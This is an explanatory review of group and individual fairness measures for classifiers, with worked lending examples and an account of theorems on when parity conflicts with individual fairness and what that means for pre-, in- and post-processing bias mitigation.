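# Choosing a bias-mitigation method for a classifier when group and individual fairness measures disagree

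## Group measures, individual measures and where a classifier can be changed

A classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into classes. Lenders use classifiers to predict which applicants will repay a loan, and employers and public agencies use them to shortlist candidates or to decide who receives a benefit. Most classifiers learn from records of past cases. If past decisions disadvantaged one sex or one racial group, the model can learn the same pattern and apply it to new cases. Researchers in algorithmic fairness look for such patterns and ways to remove them.

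Group fairness and individual fairness are two common ways to check a classifier for discrimination. Both start from a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age on which discrimination is restricted. Group fairness requires a chosen statistic, such as the approval rate or an error rate, to be equal across groups. Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar decisions. A measure closely related to individual fairness compares a person's decision with the one the same person would get if their sex or race were different.

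A classifier can pass one of these checks and fail the other. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, reviewed methods that pursue both aims and found that researchers had mostly studied the two aims separately. They say individual measures are rare in applied work because they usually require someone to say which people count as similar, whereas a group measure requires only the decisions, the outcomes and each person's group.

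A bias-mitigation method is meant to reduce a classifier's unfairness by changing its training data, training procedure or outputs. Developers use fairness measures to choose a method, but a method that improves one measure can worsen another, so the choice of measure matters.

### Measures that compare groups

In the formulas below, Ŷ is the classifier's decision, and Ŷ = 1 is a favourable decision such as granting a loan. Y is the true outcome, and Y = 1 is a good outcome such as repayment. G is a person's group, either A or B, where B is the disadvantaged group. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A that receives a favourable decision.

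The simplest group measure is the statistical parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

statistical parity gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

A gap of zero is called statistical parity or demographic parity. The disparate impact ratio compares the same two rates by division:

disparate impact ratio = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B) / P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A)

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, counted a ratio of 0.8 or less as disparate impact. They took the threshold from the "four-fifths rule" in US guidelines on employee selection. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reproduces the rule's text. Some researchers also set an upper limit of 1.25, so that the test detects a disadvantage to either group.

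The gap and the ratio can rank two classifiers differently. If a lender approves 2% of group A and 1% of group B, the gap is one percentage point, but the ratio is 0.5. If it approves 95% and 80%, the gap is 15 points, but the ratio is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths test. Reporting only one of these measures can therefore mislead readers when approval is very rare or very common.

Neither number depends on whether the decisions were right. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of an employer who reaches statistical parity at the interview stage by deliberately inviting unqualified members of the disadvantaged group and expecting them to fail. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that the same thing can happen by accident when a developer has little training data on one group, because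 the model then selects well in one group and poorly in the other. They also object that parity rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in their true outcomes. If 70% of one group and 60% of the other would repay, a lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would have a gap of 10 percentage points in approval rates.

Hardt and his co-authors proposed equalised odds instead, which compares people who have the same true outcome:

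P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

For y = 1, the formula requires both groups to have the same true positive rate, which here is the share of people who would repay whose loans the lender approves. For y = 0, it requires the same false positive rate, which is the share of people who would default whose loans the lender approves. A perfect predictor satisfies both conditions. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that keeps only the condition for y = 1, so people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups.

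Comparing error rates requires knowing the true outcome, Y. A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and in hiring the recorded outcome is often a human judgement. If past managers promoted men more readily than equally good women, a model can have equal error rates against the promotion record and still favour men as the managers did. Feldman and colleagues similarly remark that a less accurate classifier may be the desired result if the lost accuracy came from reproducing earlier discrimination.

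One more group measure reverses the condition. Predictive parity requires that approved applicants repay at the same rate in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) places predictive parity together with calibration, the equivalent requirement for scores. Calibration requires that a given score correspond to the same chance of repayment in every group.

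### Measures that compare individuals

The standard definition of individual fairness comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They treat a classifier as a mapping M that gives each person x a probability of each possible decision. The classifier is fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d is the distance between the two people, and D is the distance between their decision probabilities. The rule is called a Lipschitz condition. In its general form, D can be no more than a fixed multiple of d, and Dwork and her co-authors set that multiple to 1. For a yes-or-no decision, one of the two versions of D that they study is the difference in the probability of a yes. Two loan applicants at a distance of 0.05 may then differ in their chance of approval by at most five percentage points, and two at distance zero must have the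 same chance.

A classifier that gives everyone the same chance always meets the condition. Dwork and colleagues therefore add a loss function, which represents what the lender wants, and look for the mapping with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the condition. They show that this mapping can be found by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

Nearly all the difficulty is in defining the distance d, which has to express how alike two people are for a given task. A distance designed for lending would not suit university admission. "Fairness Through Awareness" (2011) proposes that the metric be public and open to revision, and that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it. The paper describes justifying access to such a metric as one of the most challenging parts of its framework, and fifteen years later Ferrara still names it as the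 main obstacle to using individual fairness in practice. The metric can also reproduce existing disadvantage in the decisions. If it places two applicants far apart because one of them grew up with worse schools, the Lipschitz condition permits very different decisions about them.

Zemel and colleagues offered a measure that needs no expert metric. Consistency compares each person's decision with the decisions for that person's nearest neighbours in the data. If ŷᵢ is the decision for person i, and mᵢ is the mean decision among that person's k nearest neighbours, then over n people

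consistency = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ |ŷᵢ − mᵢ|

If an approved applicant has five nearest neighbours and two of them were approved, the applicant contributes |1 − 0.4| = 0.6 to the average difference. A consistency of 1 means everyone gets the same decision as all their nearest neighbours.

The equation for this measure in the original paper mistakenly subtracts the sum of the neighbours' decisions instead of their mean. With five neighbours, a lender that approved every applicant would score 0.2 under the printed equation, although its decisions are uniform. The documentation of AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, gives the formula with the mean and a default of five neighbours.

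Consistency uses distances calculated from the data, so it doesn't need a metric from an expert. The result depends on which features the analyst includes, how they are scaled and how many neighbours are counted. If group membership is one of the features, a person's nearest neighbours will tend to come from the same group, and the measure can miss differences in treatment between groups altogether.

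The flip rate uses a much narrower idea of similarity. It is the share of cases whose decision changes when only the protected attribute is changed:

flip rate = share of people i for whom Ŷ(xᵢ, A) ≠ Ŷ(xᵢ, B)

where xᵢ stands for all of the person's other features. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, introduced the measure as the causal discrimination score and computed it over all possible inputs to a program. Lohia, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness*, call it individual bias and average it over a test sample, which is the more common practice. It requires neither a metric nor the true outcomes. The tester only has to be able to run the classifier twice on each case. One can regard it as a special case of the Lipschitz condition, in which a person and the same person with a different protected attribute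 are at distance zero.

Galhotra and his co-authors motivate the flip rate with two imaginary loan programs that have a statistical parity gap of zero but a nonzero flip rate. One program favours a "green" applicant over an otherwise identical "purple" applicant and does the opposite for another pair, so the approval rates are equal. The other approves the 30% of green applicants with the most savings and a random 30% of purple applicants.

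The flip rate has a limitation too, because it misses indirect use of the protected attribute. A classifier that does not take the attribute as an input has a flip rate of zero, even if it relies on a postcode or shopping history that reveals the attribute almost perfectly. Hardt and colleagues call such features redundant encodings. These features are the usual argument against "fairness through unawareness", the policy of deleting the protected attribute from the data. A more demanding test, counterfactual fairness, tries to detect this indirect use. As Ferrara explains, it compares a person's decision with the one they would have received if the attribute, and whatever it causes, had been different from the start. This requires a causal model of how, for example, sex affects income, and people can dispute such a model as easily as they can dispute a similarity metric.

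The measures also depend on the set of cases used to compute them. Galhotra and colleagues proved that over the full set of possible inputs, in which every combination of features occurs once, the group gap cannot exceed the flip rate. Among real applicants the gap can be larger than the flip rate, because features are correlated with group membership. In the paper's example, older people have higher incomes and larger savings on average, so a program that considers only income and savings approves them more often. Its flip rate is zero because it never uses age, but approval rates still differ between age groups.

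Some researchers have looked for a single measure of both group and individual fairness. The best-known candidate is the generalised entropy index, an inequality measure that splits exactly into a between-group part and a within-group part.

### A lending example

Suppose that a lender scores ten applicants from each of two groups, using a score that does not take group membership as an input.

- Group A: 90, 85, 80, 75, 70, 65, 55, 50, 40, 35
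- Group B: 80, 70, 65, 60, 55, 50, 45, 40, 35, 25

With a common cutoff of 60, the lender approves six of the ten applicants in group A and four of the ten in group B. The statistical parity gap is 20 points and the disparate impact ratio is 0.67, below 0.8. The flip rate is 0 because an applicant with a given score gets the same decision in either group.

The lender can close the gap by lowering the cutoff for group B to 50, which gives each group six approvals. However, applicants who score 50 or 55 are then approved in group B but refused in group A. Each group has one applicant at each of these scores, so four of the twenty applicants would get a different decision in the other group, a flip rate of 20%.

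To compare error rates as well, suppose that half of each group would repay. In group A, these are the applicants who score 90, 85, 80, 75 and 55, and in group B, those who score 80, 70, 65, 60 and 50. The consistency measure compares each applicant with their neighbours, the four other applicants with the closest scores, regardless of group.

| Measure | Cutoff of 60 for both groups | Cutoff of 60 for A and 50 for B |
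|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, A and B | 60% and 40% | 60% and 60% |
| Statistical parity gap | 20 points | 0 points |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| True positive rate, A and B | 80% and 80% | 80% and 100% |
| False positive rate, A and B | 40% and 0% | 40% and 20% |
| Flip rate | 0% | 20% |
| Consistency | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Both individual measures get worse when the lender lowers the cutoff for B. The group measures also conflict with each other. The common cutoff satisfies equal opportunity because the lender approves four of the five people in each group who would repay, but lowering B's cutoff to produce statistical parity makes these approval rates unequal.

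The right-hand column shows how summarising equalised odds in one figure can mislead. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the AIF360 toolkit, defines the average odds difference as the mean of the differences in true positive rates and false positive rates. Taking B minus A, those differences are +20 and −20 points, so their mean is zero, which would indicate perfect equality even though both rates differ by 20 points. Benítez-Peña and colleagues write equalised odds as a signed average of the same kind. It is safer to report the two differences separately, or to average their absolute values.

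The lender could instead have closed the statistical parity gap by raising the cutoff for group A to 75. Each group would then have four approvals, but two people in group A would lose their loans and nobody in group B would gain one. Five applicants score at least 60 and less than 75, so the flip rate would be 25%. The gap is zero after either change, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

Even the common cutoff fails the Lipschitz condition under a natural metric. Let the distance between two applicants be the difference in their scores divided by 100. The applicant who scores 60 is certain to be approved and the applicants who score 55 are certain to be refused, although they are only 0.05 apart. Any sharp cutoff creates such a jump, which is why Dwork and her co-authors work with probabilities. A lottery that gave each applicant a chance of approval equal to their score, so that a score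 of 55 meant a 55% chance, would satisfy the condition exactly. It would approve an expected 64.5% of group A and 52.5% of group B, a gap of 12 points. Few lenders would accept this rule, because it would refuse the best applicant 10% of the time.

With ten people per group, one decision shifts an approval rate by ten points. The 20-point gap has a standard error of about 22 points, so a gap that large could easily arise by chance. For this reason, Ferrara criticises the usual practice of comparing one number with a fixed threshold and recommends statistical tests that adapt to group size. The problem is worst for small groups defined by several attributes, such as older women of one ethnic minority.

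### Where a classifier can be changed

Developers can change the training data (pre-processing), the training procedure (in-processing) or the finished model's outputs (post-processing). According to Bellamy and colleagues, the choice depends on the team's access. A team can use pre-processing if it may modify the training data and in-processing if it may change the learning procedure. If it can only query a finished model, it is limited to post-processing. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) covers 341 publications, of which 212 used in-processing, 123 pre-processing and 56 post-processing, with some counted more than once.

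**Pre-processing** changes the data before any model learns from them, such as by giving some records more weight or editing features that reveal the protected attribute. It requires access to the training data, including each person's group, and the ability to train a new model. Any learning algorithm can then use the repaired data. According to Ferrara, the edits can destroy legitimate predictive patterns, and these methods often lack strong guarantees about the loss of accuracy. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) also found that classifiers trained on pre-processed data still showed substantial unfairness in experiments. Reweighting does not require the protected attribute when the model makes decisions, but some methods that transform features do, because they must also transform each new applicant's features. One version of the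 method of Zemel and colleagues, for example, has separate parameters for each group, so the user must know an applicant's group before applying it.

**In-processing** changes what the model optimises during training. A typical method adds penalties to the usual prediction error:

total loss = prediction error + λ₁ × (group unfairness) + λ₂ × (individual unfairness)

The developer sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂, and most methods include only one of the two penalties. This approach requires control over training and a record of the protected attribute in the training data. Ferrara credits it with the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but says its main drawback is that the methods are tied to particular types of model. One exception is the method of Agarwal and colleagues, which runs an ordinary learning algorithm repeatedly, counting some errors more heavily than others. It uses the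 protected attribute only in training, so the finished classifier does not need it. That classifier is a random mixture of several models, so two applicants with identical features can receive different decisions if the draw selects a different model for each.

**Post-processing** leaves the model alone and adjusts its scores or decisions. The lowered cutoff in the lending example, known as a group-specific threshold, is one such adjustment. Hardt and colleagues show that the developer needs only data on how scores, groups and true outcomes are related to build the adjustment, and the user needs only a person's score and group to apply it. A fixed cutoff for each group can achieve equal opportunity, while equalised odds may require a random element near the cutoffs. Lohia and colleagues expect post-processing to become more important as companies increasingly deploy models that other companies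 built, with little access to the internals. Methods in a small in-between category, described in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) as "intra-processing", adjust a trained model but rely on some knowledge of its structure, such as the nodes of a decision tree.

Post-processing usually requires the protected attribute for every new decision, and this requirement often determines whether it can be used. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2018) notes that using the attribute at that point is infeasible or illegal in some applications. In its example, only a regulator holds data on race. The regulator and the company might be able to train a model together once, using cryptography to keep the data secret, but they probably could not repeat the procedure for every applicant. Post-processing without the attribute is possible in some settings.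 *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026), which concerns models that predict a number, develops adjustments both for cases where the attribute is available at decision time ("aware") and for cases where it is not ("unaware").

If the final classifier does not receive the protected attribute, its flip rate is zero whatever the developer did to the data or the training objective, so a flip rate of zero after mitigation is no evidence that the method helped individuals. Consistency, or a Lipschitz check with a defensible metric, is more informative in that case. With group-specific thresholds, everyone whose score falls between the two cutoffs would get a different decision in the other group, so the flip rate is the share of applicants who score in that range. Developers have to measure it on the adjusted decisions, as Lohia and colleagues do, because a test of the original score would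 still show zero.

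## Mathematical results on when the two kinds of measure conflict

In the lending example, lowering one group's cutoff closed the statistical parity gap but raised the flip rate. A single example can't show whether a better method would have avoided this. Several researchers have therefore tried to prove when group and individual measures have to conflict and when a classifier can satisfy both. Most of their results concern statistical parity. The answers depend on whether parity must be exact or approximate, how the researchers measure the distance between two people, and whether a difference in the protected attribute adds to that distance.

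### How large a gap individual fairness permits

Dwork and colleagues asked how far apart two groups' approval rates can be when a classifier satisfies the Lipschitz condition. Their answer uses the earthmover distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If each group's distribution is a pile of earth, the earthmover distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by the distance it travels:

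d_EM(A, B) = the minimum of Σ h(x, y) d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between people x and y under the similarity metric, and h(x, y) is the share of group A that a plan moves from x to y. The plan must move all of group A so that its distribution matches group B's.

The theorem is that the parity gap of a Lipschitz classifier cannot exceed this distance. The reasoning is easiest to follow when the two groups are the same size:

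1. Pair each member of group A with a member of group B.
2. By the Lipschitz condition, the two people in a pair differ in their chance of approval by at most the distance between them.
3. A group's approval rate is the average of its members' chances. The gap between the groups is therefore no larger than the average distance within pairs.
4. This is true of every possible pairing. The pairing with the smallest average distance gives the tightest limit, and that average is the earthmover distance.

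For the twenty applicants in the lending example, the pairing with the smallest average distance has an average of 0.12, so no Lipschitz rule could produce a gap above 12 points. The lottery that set each applicant's chance equal to their score produced a gap of exactly 12 points.

When no two people are more than 1 apart, some Lipschitz classifier has a gap equal to the earthmover distance. Individual fairness therefore guarantees near-parity only when the groups have nearly the same distribution of relevant features. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025), which calls the earthmover distance the Wasserstein distance, restates the theorem as a condition for achieving both kinds of fairness at once. This is slightly too strong, because the theorem describes the worst case among Lipschitz classifiers. For example, giving everyone the same chance of a loan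 satisfies both requirements however much the groups differ.

The gap between men and women that the Lipschitz condition permits depends on the metric. If the metric ignores sex but includes income, the earthmover distance between the two groups reflects their difference in income. If the metric also added 0.3 to the distance between any man and any woman, the earthmover distance would rise by 0.3, since every pair contains one man and one woman. The condition could then permit a gap up to 30 percentage points larger.

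The theorem applies to any two sets of people, so applying it only to those who would repay gives a limit on the difference in true positive rates. If two people's decision probabilities are compared by ratio instead of difference, the earthmover distance is still an upper limit, but Dwork and her co-authors left open the question of when a classifier can reach it.

Parity offers no similar guarantee to individuals. In one of the paper's examples, an advertiser shows a product equally often to two groups, but picks people who are likely to want it in one group and people who are very unlikely to want it in the other.

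### Fair affirmative action

The same paper considers what to do when the groups differ a great deal. In its example, a protected group makes up 10% of the population, and a metric related to credit scores separates everyone into a low cluster and a high cluster. People in the same cluster are very similar, and the two clusters are far apart. In a population of 100, the low cluster contains nine of the ten protected people and nine others, while the high cluster contains the remaining protected person and 81 others.

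Suppose a lender shows its better loan offer only to the high cluster. This satisfies the Lipschitz condition, but 90% of the majority and 10% of the protected group see the better offer.

Requiring parity as well would force the lender to treat everyone nearly alike. The protected people in the low cluster would have to see the better offer about as often as people in the high cluster do, and so would the nine others who resemble them. But if the gap is accepted, a lender hostile to the protected group could replace the worse offer with a deliberately off-putting message, which would drive away nine-tenths of that group but only a tenth of everyone else.

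Dwork and colleagues propose "fair affirmative action", which keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group, gives it up between groups and insists on parity. It has two steps:

1. Match each member of the protected group to one or more members of the other group, at the smallest total distance. Similar members of the protected group must get similar matches, and the matches must spread evenly over the other group.
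2. Find the best Lipschitz classifier for the other group alone, with a loss function that also counts the lender's losses on the protected people matched to each person. Each protected person then gets the average treatment of their matches.

The resulting classifier satisfies parity up to a tolerance that the developer chooses, and it satisfies the Lipschitz condition within both groups. Between groups, it will treat some pairs of people more differently than their distance allows. For any member of the other group, this excess, averaged over the protected group, is no larger than the average distance between people and their matches. This limit on unequal treatment between individuals is again the earthmover distance, now computed with the extra matching rule.

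A developer could reach parity more simply by dropping every comparison between the groups, but a lender could then deliberately pick unqualified members of the protected group. Matching people at the smallest distance protects against this. The paper also suggests that distances between groups may be less reliable than distances within them, which would be a reason to relax the condition between groups first.

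Another option is to change the metric. If unequal access to resources has hidden some people's potential, the strongest members of the disadvantaged group could count as similar to the strongest members of the other group. The Lipschitz condition would then lead to parity by itself. The paper does not solve the case of overlapping protected groups.

*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) also uses a separate classifier for each group, in a setting where people can alter their features to get a better decision. According to the paper, requiring exact parity between the groups' approval rates can leave the optimisation problem without a solution. The method includes a parameter that sets how closely the rates must agree.

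### Why equal scores end up unequal

A developer who cannot retrain a model may still be able to adjust its scores. Benítez-Peña and colleagues argue that doing so to achieve parity violates individual fairness. Suppose the scores have different distributions in the two groups, and the developer wants the adjusted scores to have the same distribution in both while changing them as little as possible. The adjustment then has to depend on group membership. For at least one original score, a member of group A and a member of group B who both had that score will receive different adjusted scores. The distance between them was zero, so this violates the Lipschitz condition whatever multiple of the distance it allows.

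The argument is sound for the smallest adjustment. The review's broader claim, that independence from the group *necessarily* requires group-dependent treatment, is false. Giving everyone the same score also makes scores independent of the group. There can be useful exceptions for yes-or-no decisions too. If the score distributions differ but the same share of each group scores above 60, a common cutoff of 60 gives parity. The conflict comes from wanting both parity and to keep as much as possible of the information about people in the scores.

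Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, count parity and individual fairness as compatible only if the most accurate solution that satisfies parity also satisfies individual fairness. This excludes constant scores and random noise, which satisfy both definitions but are useless.

When accuracy is measured by squared error, the best correction depends on a person's rank within their own group. In the paper's example, a college predicts the grade averages of equal numbers of men and women. At each percentile, the correction replaces the men's and women's predicted grades with the average of the two. If women's predictions are 0.2 higher at every percentile, the correction adds 0.1 to every man's prediction and subtracts 0.1 from every woman's. A man and a woman who both had a predicted grade of 3.4 now have 3.5 and 3.3.

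Xu and Strohmer describe the two aims as different ideas of similarity. The correction gives the same result to people with the same rank in their own group ("relative similarity"), while individual fairness requires the same result for people with the same score overall ("absolute similarity"). Relative similarity is close to the altered metric that Dwork and her co-authors suggested for affirmative action.

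### What the best correction demands of the data

Xu and Strohmer proved that the best correction breaks the Lipschitz condition for every multiple K if the original scores do not already satisfy parity and the correction can handle every possible score in every group.

Requiring only approximate parity does not resolve the conflict. The best way to remove part of the disparity is to move every score the same fraction of the way to its fully corrected value. After a tenth of the correction, the man and woman who both had predicted grades of 3.4 would have 3.41 and 3.39, but individual fairness allows no difference between two people at distance zero.

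The best correction can therefore satisfy a Lipschitz condition only if the scores already show parity or the groups' scores never overlap. The authors consider both unlikely in practice, and add that a model should be able to handle overlap even if the sample contains none. The theorem also assumes that the distance excludes the protected attribute. If there were some distance between men and women with equal predicted grades, a large enough K would permit the college's correction.

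A looser condition allows more. It requires that two people whose scores are within ε of each other end up within δ of each other. If L is the largest change that the correction makes to any score, then Xu and Strohmer show that the best correction satisfies the looser condition whenever

L ≤ (δ − ε) / 2

Two people who start at most ε apart can each move by at most L, so they end up at most ε + 2L apart, which is no more than δ. In the college example L is 0.1, so if ε is 0.05, δ has to be at least 0.25. The paper also shows that no looser limit on L would work for all data. Its counterexample uses two bell-shaped distributions with equal widths and different means, where the best correction shifts each group by a fixed amount, as in the college example.

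If δ is too small for full parity, a developer can still remove part of the disparity. The share they can certainly remove is (δ − ε)/(2L). The college could remove half of the disparity if δ exceeded ε by 0.1.

Xu and Strohmer calculated these quantities for two real datasets. In the first, models predicted the grades of 20,454 law students, grouped as white and non-white. L was 0.959 for a linear regression and 1.250 for a neural network. The theorem then guarantees that full parity is acceptable only if students with almost identical predictions may end up 1.92 or 2.50 apart, respectively, on the models' scale. In the second, models predicted the crime rates of 1,994 US communities, grouped by whether more than 30% of residents were African American, and L was 1.045 and 1.385, respectively.

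The figures for L are upper estimates that depend on the single largest change, so one unusual person can make the guarantee look much worse than the typical treatment. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so a correction that fails it may still be acceptable when the developer checks actual pairs of people. The check should cover the whole system, because the model can give similar people different scores before the correction is applied. If the model gives people at distance ε in their features scores at most Kε apart, their corrected scores can be as much as Kε + 2L apart.

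The theorems assume continuous scores and squared error. When many people share the same score, the best correction may need to be random. In the continuous case, Xu and Strohmer found that adding independent noise to the corrected scores doesn't restore the Lipschitz condition, even in versions of the condition that compare people's average results or distributions of results.

Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, also study partial corrections. They find the most accurate predictions that keep the difference between groups within a chosen tolerance. With two groups and squared error, the best correction, and so whose predictions have to change, depends on which version of the Wasserstein distance the tolerance limits. For W₁, which averages the gaps between people at the same rank in their groups, the best correction reduces every gap by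 the same amount, stopping at zero. For W₂, which averages the squared gaps, it shrinks every gap by the same proportion. For W∞, which counts only the largest gap, it reduces gaps above a ceiling to that ceiling and leaves smaller ones unchanged.

The table shows each rule applied to gaps of 2, 6 and 10 points at three equally common ranks. Each rule's settings leave an average gap of 3 points.

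| Distance limited | Rule | Remaining gaps | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ | Subtract 3.5 points, stopping at zero | 0, 2.5 and 6.5 | 3.5 points |
| W₂ | Halve every gap | 1, 3 and 5 | 5 points |
| W∞ | Cap every gap at 3.5 points | 2, 3.5 and 3.5 | 6.5 points |

The average disparity is the same in each row, but the W∞ rule moves some people almost twice as far as the W₁ rule. A developer who wants to keep L small has reason to prefer W₁, although it leaves a larger maximum gap than W∞.

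### Yes-or-no decisions

In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) extend the analysis to decisions such as approving or refusing a loan. They consider every possible decision rule, including rules that use the protected attribute, and ask which are on the Pareto frontier of group fairness and value to the decision-maker. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule does at least as well on both criteria and better on one.

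They proved that every rule on the frontier applies a cutoff to each person's probability of success, with a separate cutoff for each group. For approval rates, the reason can be seen in a lender that refuses one applicant and approves another from the same group who is less likely to repay. Swapping the two decisions would raise the lender's expected profit without changing the group's approval rate, so the original rule was not on the frontier. When no such swaps remain, the lender approves everyone in the group above some cutoff.

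Earlier theorems covered only exact parity for particular measures, but this one also covers every degree of partial fairness. Unless the most profitable common cutoff already gives parity, reducing the gap with the least loss of profit requires different cutoffs for different groups, as in the lending example.

The frontier depends on the population, the fairness measure and the values attached to each outcome. It doesn't depend on whether the developer uses pre-processing, in-processing or post-processing, so changing stages cannot avoid the conflict. In an example from Wilms and Heitz, an in-processing method produces group-specific cutoffs without access to the protected attribute, because other features reveal it. Such a model has a flip rate of zero but still treats people with equal chances of success differently by group.

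Some group measures lead to worse treatment of individuals. If the measure is the approval rate, the best rule always approves the people above a cutoff. With predictive parity, or with measures of how much a decision helps or harms the person, the best rule can approve the people below a cutoff in one group and refuse those with better prospects. A developer can detect this by checking whether, within each group, approval becomes more likely as the probability of success rises.

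Both findings assume that the developer knows each person's true probability of success. With estimated probabilities, a developer can only approximate the frontier. The theorem also permits a different rule for each group, which the law may forbid.

*Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) studies the best classifier that satisfies parity without using the protected attribute. Such a classifier can violate envy-freeness within groups, which requires that if the unconstrained classifier would accept one member of a group and reject another, correcting for parity does not reverse those decisions. A reversal can happen because the classifier has to favour features that are common in the disadvantaged group. If that group is women, a man whose record resembles a typical woman's may be accepted while a better-qualified man is rejected. Withholding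 the attribute can therefore shift some of the unequal treatment from between groups to within them.

### Conflicts over error rates and base rates

Among group measures, parity conflicts most directly with individual fairness, but other group measures conflict with one another. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that when two groups have different base rates (shares of good outcomes), a score can be calibrated in each group and have equal error rates only if it predicts perfectly. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) generalises this result and proves that no finite checklist of group criteria can certify a model as fair.

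A model can still be approximately fair and keep some predictive value if the developer removes only part of the information about group membership from its features. The more the base rates differ, the more fairness the developer must give up to keep the same predictive value. The theorem compares only groups, so it does not show how a model that nearly satisfies several criteria treats similar individuals.

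*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) proposes adjusting the data to approximate a hypothetical fair world in which the groups have equal base rates, and argues that the conflict between group and individual fairness disappears there. This is consistent with the theorems above, which show a conflict only when the groups' distributions differ. However, the decisions still apply to real people, and a man and a woman whose actual records are identical may get different decisions if the adjustment makes their records differ. This will seem fair only to someone who compares the adjusted records rather than the actual ones.

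### Splitting inequality between and within groups

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, avoid the need for a similarity metric by borrowing an inequality index from economics. They first give each person a benefit:

benefit = prediction − label + 1

The label is the true outcome, with 1 for someone who would repay and 0 for someone who would default. A person whose decision matches their label has a benefit of 1. Someone who would default but gets a loan has a benefit of 2, and someone who would repay but is refused has a benefit of 0.

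The generalised entropy index then measures how unequal the benefits are. With n people, a benefit of bᵢ for person i, a mean benefit of μ and an index parameter α other than 0 or 1,

index = [1 / (nα(α − 1))] × Σᵢ [(bᵢ/μ)^α − 1]

The index is zero when everyone has the same benefit. A larger α gives more weight to people with unusually high benefits. The paper's experiments use α = 2, which makes the index half the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean.

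The total is exactly the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part. The between-group part is the index recalculated after replacing each person's benefit with their group's mean. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group.

Suppose that two groups have four people each. Group A has benefits of 1, 1, 1 and 2, because the lender approves one person who would default. Group B has benefits of 1, 1, 1 and 0, because the lender refuses one person who would repay. The overall mean is 1, so with α = 2 the index is

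(1/16) × [(2² − 1) + (0² − 1)] = 2/16 = 0.125

The six people with a benefit of 1 add nothing. For the between-group part, everyone in group A has the group mean of 1.25 and everyone in group B has 0.75:

(1/16) × [4 × (1.25² − 1) + 4 × (0.75² − 1)] = 0.5/16 = 0.031

Now suppose the lender makes one more error in each group, opposite to the first. It refuses someone in group A who would repay and approves someone in group B who would default.

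| | Benefits in group A | Benefits in group B | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One error in each group | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| Two errors in each group | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The lender now makes twice as many mistakes, and total inequality has doubled. But the groups have equal mean benefits, so a developer who looked only at inequality between groups would report that the unfairness was gone.

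Speicher and colleagues proved a general version of this for two classifiers that meet the same accuracy requirement, one with the lowest possible total inequality and the other with the lowest possible between-group inequality. If their between-group inequality differs, the second classifier has more inequality within groups and more in total. This is because no classifier can have a lower total than the first, so any reduction between groups must come with at least as large an increase within them. Speicher and colleagues break ties in total inequality in favour of the smaller between-group part, so the increase must be strictly larger than the reduction.

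The comparison is with the classifier that has the least total inequality, but most developers start with a model trained for accuracy. Reducing that model's between-group inequality may lower or raise the total, so the developer has to calculate both between-group and within-group inequality before and after the change.

The between-group part also differs from the statistical parity gap. With this definition of benefit, a group's mean benefit is its approval rate minus its base rate, plus 1. The between-group part is therefore zero when the difference between approval rate and base rate is the same in every group. Approving exactly the people who would repay gives an index of zero, even when it fails statistical parity.

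Group size also affects between-group inequality. In one of the paper's examples, two groups contain 70% and 30% of the people who deserve an unfavourable decision. A correct refusal counts as a benefit of 1 and a wrong approval as 0. If the false positive rate is 80% in the larger group and 60% in the smaller one, between-group inequality is 0.06. Exchanging the two rates lowers it to 0.04, although they still differ by 20 percentage points.

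The total is an individual measure in a different sense from the Lipschitz condition, because it treats people as alike if they have the same true outcome, whatever their other features or protected attribute. Swapping two people's benefits leaves the total unchanged, so it can't be used to detect whether two applicants with similar records got different decisions. Like equalised odds, it relies on correct labels, which is a weakness when the recorded outcomes are biased. However, it does count the errors made by some rules that satisfy the Lipschitz condition, such as approving everyone or reversing every decision of a classifier that satisfies the condition.

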